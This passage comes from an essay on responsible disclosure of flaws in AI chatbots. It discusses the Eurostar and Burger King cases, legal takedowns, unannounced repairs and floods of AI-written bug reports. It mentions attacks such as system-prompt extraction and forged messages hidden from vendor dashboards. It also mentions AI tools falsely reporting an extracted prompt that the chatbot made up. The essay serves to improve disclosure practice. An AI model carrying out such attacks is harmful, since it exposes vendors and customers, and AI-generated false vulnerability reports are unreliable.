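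Other testers have less evidence for the severity they claim. The dispute over the Eurostar findings was mostly about severity, and D'Angelo thought the conclusions would have been reasonable in an internal review but didn't amount to a public vulnerability disclosure. Headlines then exaggerate further. City AM wrote in its headline that the chatbot "left customers exposed", but in the article Eurostar said no sensitive customer data was at risk and the testers said they hadn't tried to reach any. Testers can't control headlines, but they can make mistakes less likely by putting what the test demonstrated in the title and first paragraph and discussing possible future risks in a separate section.

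Companies often suspect that testers are after publicity, and often they are right. A flaw in a famous brand's product gets a security company far more attention than the same flaw in an obscure plugin. This is a poor reason to dismiss a report, because the flaw is just as real and publicity may be the only reward for uninvited work. Pen Test Partners sells security tests and surely benefited from the Eurostar coverage, yet it kept quiet for more than six months. The motive matters more when it affects the tester's behavior, such as by encouraging the most dramatic wording or a rush to publish before a competitor. Showing the company a draft a few days before publication helps, because a tester who expects the company's engineers to read every sentence is likely to write more carefully. The company can correct mistakes but not veto the post.

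Disclosure can also go wrong when testers take more data than the report needs. The two researchers said they kept no customer data from RBI, according to BeyondMachines. But they also wrote that they could listen to customers' drive-through conversations and that this "happened too". Deleting a recording doesn't undo having listened to it. They could have shown the flaw with a list of file names, or with one recording that they stopped as soon as they heard a voice. The same restraint applies to chat transcripts. A tester should decide before starting how much data would prove the point, write down everything they open, and tell the company when they have deleted it.

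It is unclear whether the pair published too early. They reported the flaws within an hour of finding them, according to Security Boulevard's *Burger King’s ‘Very Bad’ Bugs Leaked Your Data, Claim Gagged Hackers* (2025), and BeyondMachines says RBI apparently repaired all of them the same day. CISA gives the repair date as 6 September, which is also when PC Gamer says the post appeared. If all of this is right, the report, repair and post came on the same day, and RBI had no time before publication to check that the repair worked or to look for earlier intruders. But CISA may have used the date of the post as the latest possible date for the repair.

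Waiting a week or two after the repair would have done the researchers little harm. But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time. If Kaya and colleagues had published the plugins' names along with the attack in October 2024, they would have exposed thousands of websites while the biggest vendor was still working on its repair. After that repair, withholding the other plugins' names mostly protected vendors that weren't fixing anything. Testers can therefore agree to extend a deadline if the company describes its progress, and otherwise keep to the original date.

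### The takedown of the Burger King post

The post was online for less than two days. The researchers removed it after Cyble, a contractor acting for Burger King, complained under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This American law lets copyright owners quickly get copied material taken off the internet. Companies that want something removed often use it because they don't have to go to court first.

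But the complaint seems to have had little to do with copyright. As the researchers quoted it to CISA, it alleged trademark infringement and claimed that the post "promotes illegal activity and spreads false information". Security Boulevard reports that it also alleged damage to the company's reputation. None of these is a copyright claim, though the researchers may not have quoted the whole complaint. If RBI thought the post contained false statements, it could have listed them and asked for corrections. Instead, according to *Security Leaders Discuss Restaurant Brands International's Vulnerabilities* (Alger, 2025), the company threatened the researchers with legal action.

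RBI's takedown failed to suppress the embarrassing blog post. Archived copies stayed online, and journalists quoted from them and reported on the complaint. On 31 October, CISA published an advisory that put the same flaws on the official government record. It credited both researchers, linked to the archived post and included their description of the complaint.

Takedowns can work, but the public doesn't find out when they do, so nearly all the known cases are failures. A less stubborn researcher who received the same letter might have deleted the post and never reported a flaw again. Losing those future reports would do more harm than losing the post, because flaws in other companies' chatbots would still be there for criminals to find.

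The people who repaired the flaws may not have known about the complaint. Large companies hire contractors to look for misuse of their brands, and such a search would turn up a post called "We Hacked Burger King". A company could prevent this kind of accident by requiring the person who handled a security report to read any legal letter about it before the company or a contractor sends it. Some cases still call for a lawyer, for example when a tester publishes customers' chats or demands money, but a post that makes the company look careless does not.

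### Repairs that nobody announces

RBI repaired its flaws quickly but never acknowledged the researchers. Because the company hadn't published a repair date, CISA, a government agency, had to rely on the two pseudonymous hackers who reported the flaws. Its advisory could say only that, according to them, RBI had fixed the flaws on 6 September.

Yellow.ai also fixed its chatbot without acknowledging the report, and Donald could only guess how Eurostar had fixed its own. When a company stays silent about a fix, the tester can't check whether it removed the cause or mainly filters out known attack wordings, as Zenity suspected of Microsoft's fix for Copilot Studio.

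Companies have reasons to say little, since a public statement can attract lawsuits and more testers, and a vendor's clients may have nothing to install if it has repaired the flaw on its own server. But those clients may still need to search their records for earlier attacks. Customers whose recordings or chats were open to strangers also have an interest in knowing, even where the law doesn't require anyone to tell them.

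Most of the benefit comes from one private email to the tester. In it, the company should say what it changed and when, whether it found signs of earlier misuse, and whether the tester may try the attack again. Lenovo at least confirmed its chatbot's flaw and thanked the researchers publicly. If other companies run the affected software, the vendor should tell them too, usually through a CVE number.

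### Reports written by AI

Companies have also become warier of reports because there are so many of them. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into a huge number of devices. He ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, largely to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports, many of them written by AI. By his account, more than 15% of reports were once real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were.

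That drop greatly increases the work of checking reports. If a share p of reports is real and each takes t hours to check, the team spends t/p hours for every real flaw. At one hour per report, that time rises from under 7 hours when 15% are real to 20 hours when 5% are. A volunteer project can't keep that up for long, and a small chatbot vendor would struggle too.

By April 2026, Stenberg was saying that the bad reports had largely given way to a flood of security reports, many of them really good, that took him hours a day to handle. This may be harder to manage, because somebody has to write a fix for each good report, while a team can simply close a worthless one. It also makes "no AI-written reports" a bad rule, since a company that applied it in late 2026 would be throwing away some of its best information.

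False reports of chatbot flaws are especially easy to produce, even by accident. An AI tool might report that it extracted a support chatbot's system prompt when the chatbot had made one up. The vendor's staff can't dismiss the report after one failed attempt to reproduce the attack, because a real attack may work only one time in ten. Polished writing no longer helps them recognize genuine reports, since false reports now have it too.

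Vendors can check a report against their own logs. If the report includes the conversation identifier, the time of each attempt and the full text of the exchange, software can compare it with the server's records before a person reads it. A conversation invented by a model, however convincing, won't appear in those records. Software can also compare the system prompt in the report with the real one. Checking the logs only works if the vendor records what the server actually received, which the plugins that hid forged messages from their dashboards didn't do.

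Such a filter should sort reports without deleting any. A genuine tester may have left out an identifier, or the flaw may not appear in the logs, as with code that runs on an employee's screen. Every tester should still get a receipt and a way to ask for a human to read the report. If a company closes every report it can't match, testers will soon bypass the reporting process and contact its head of security directly, for example on LinkedIn.
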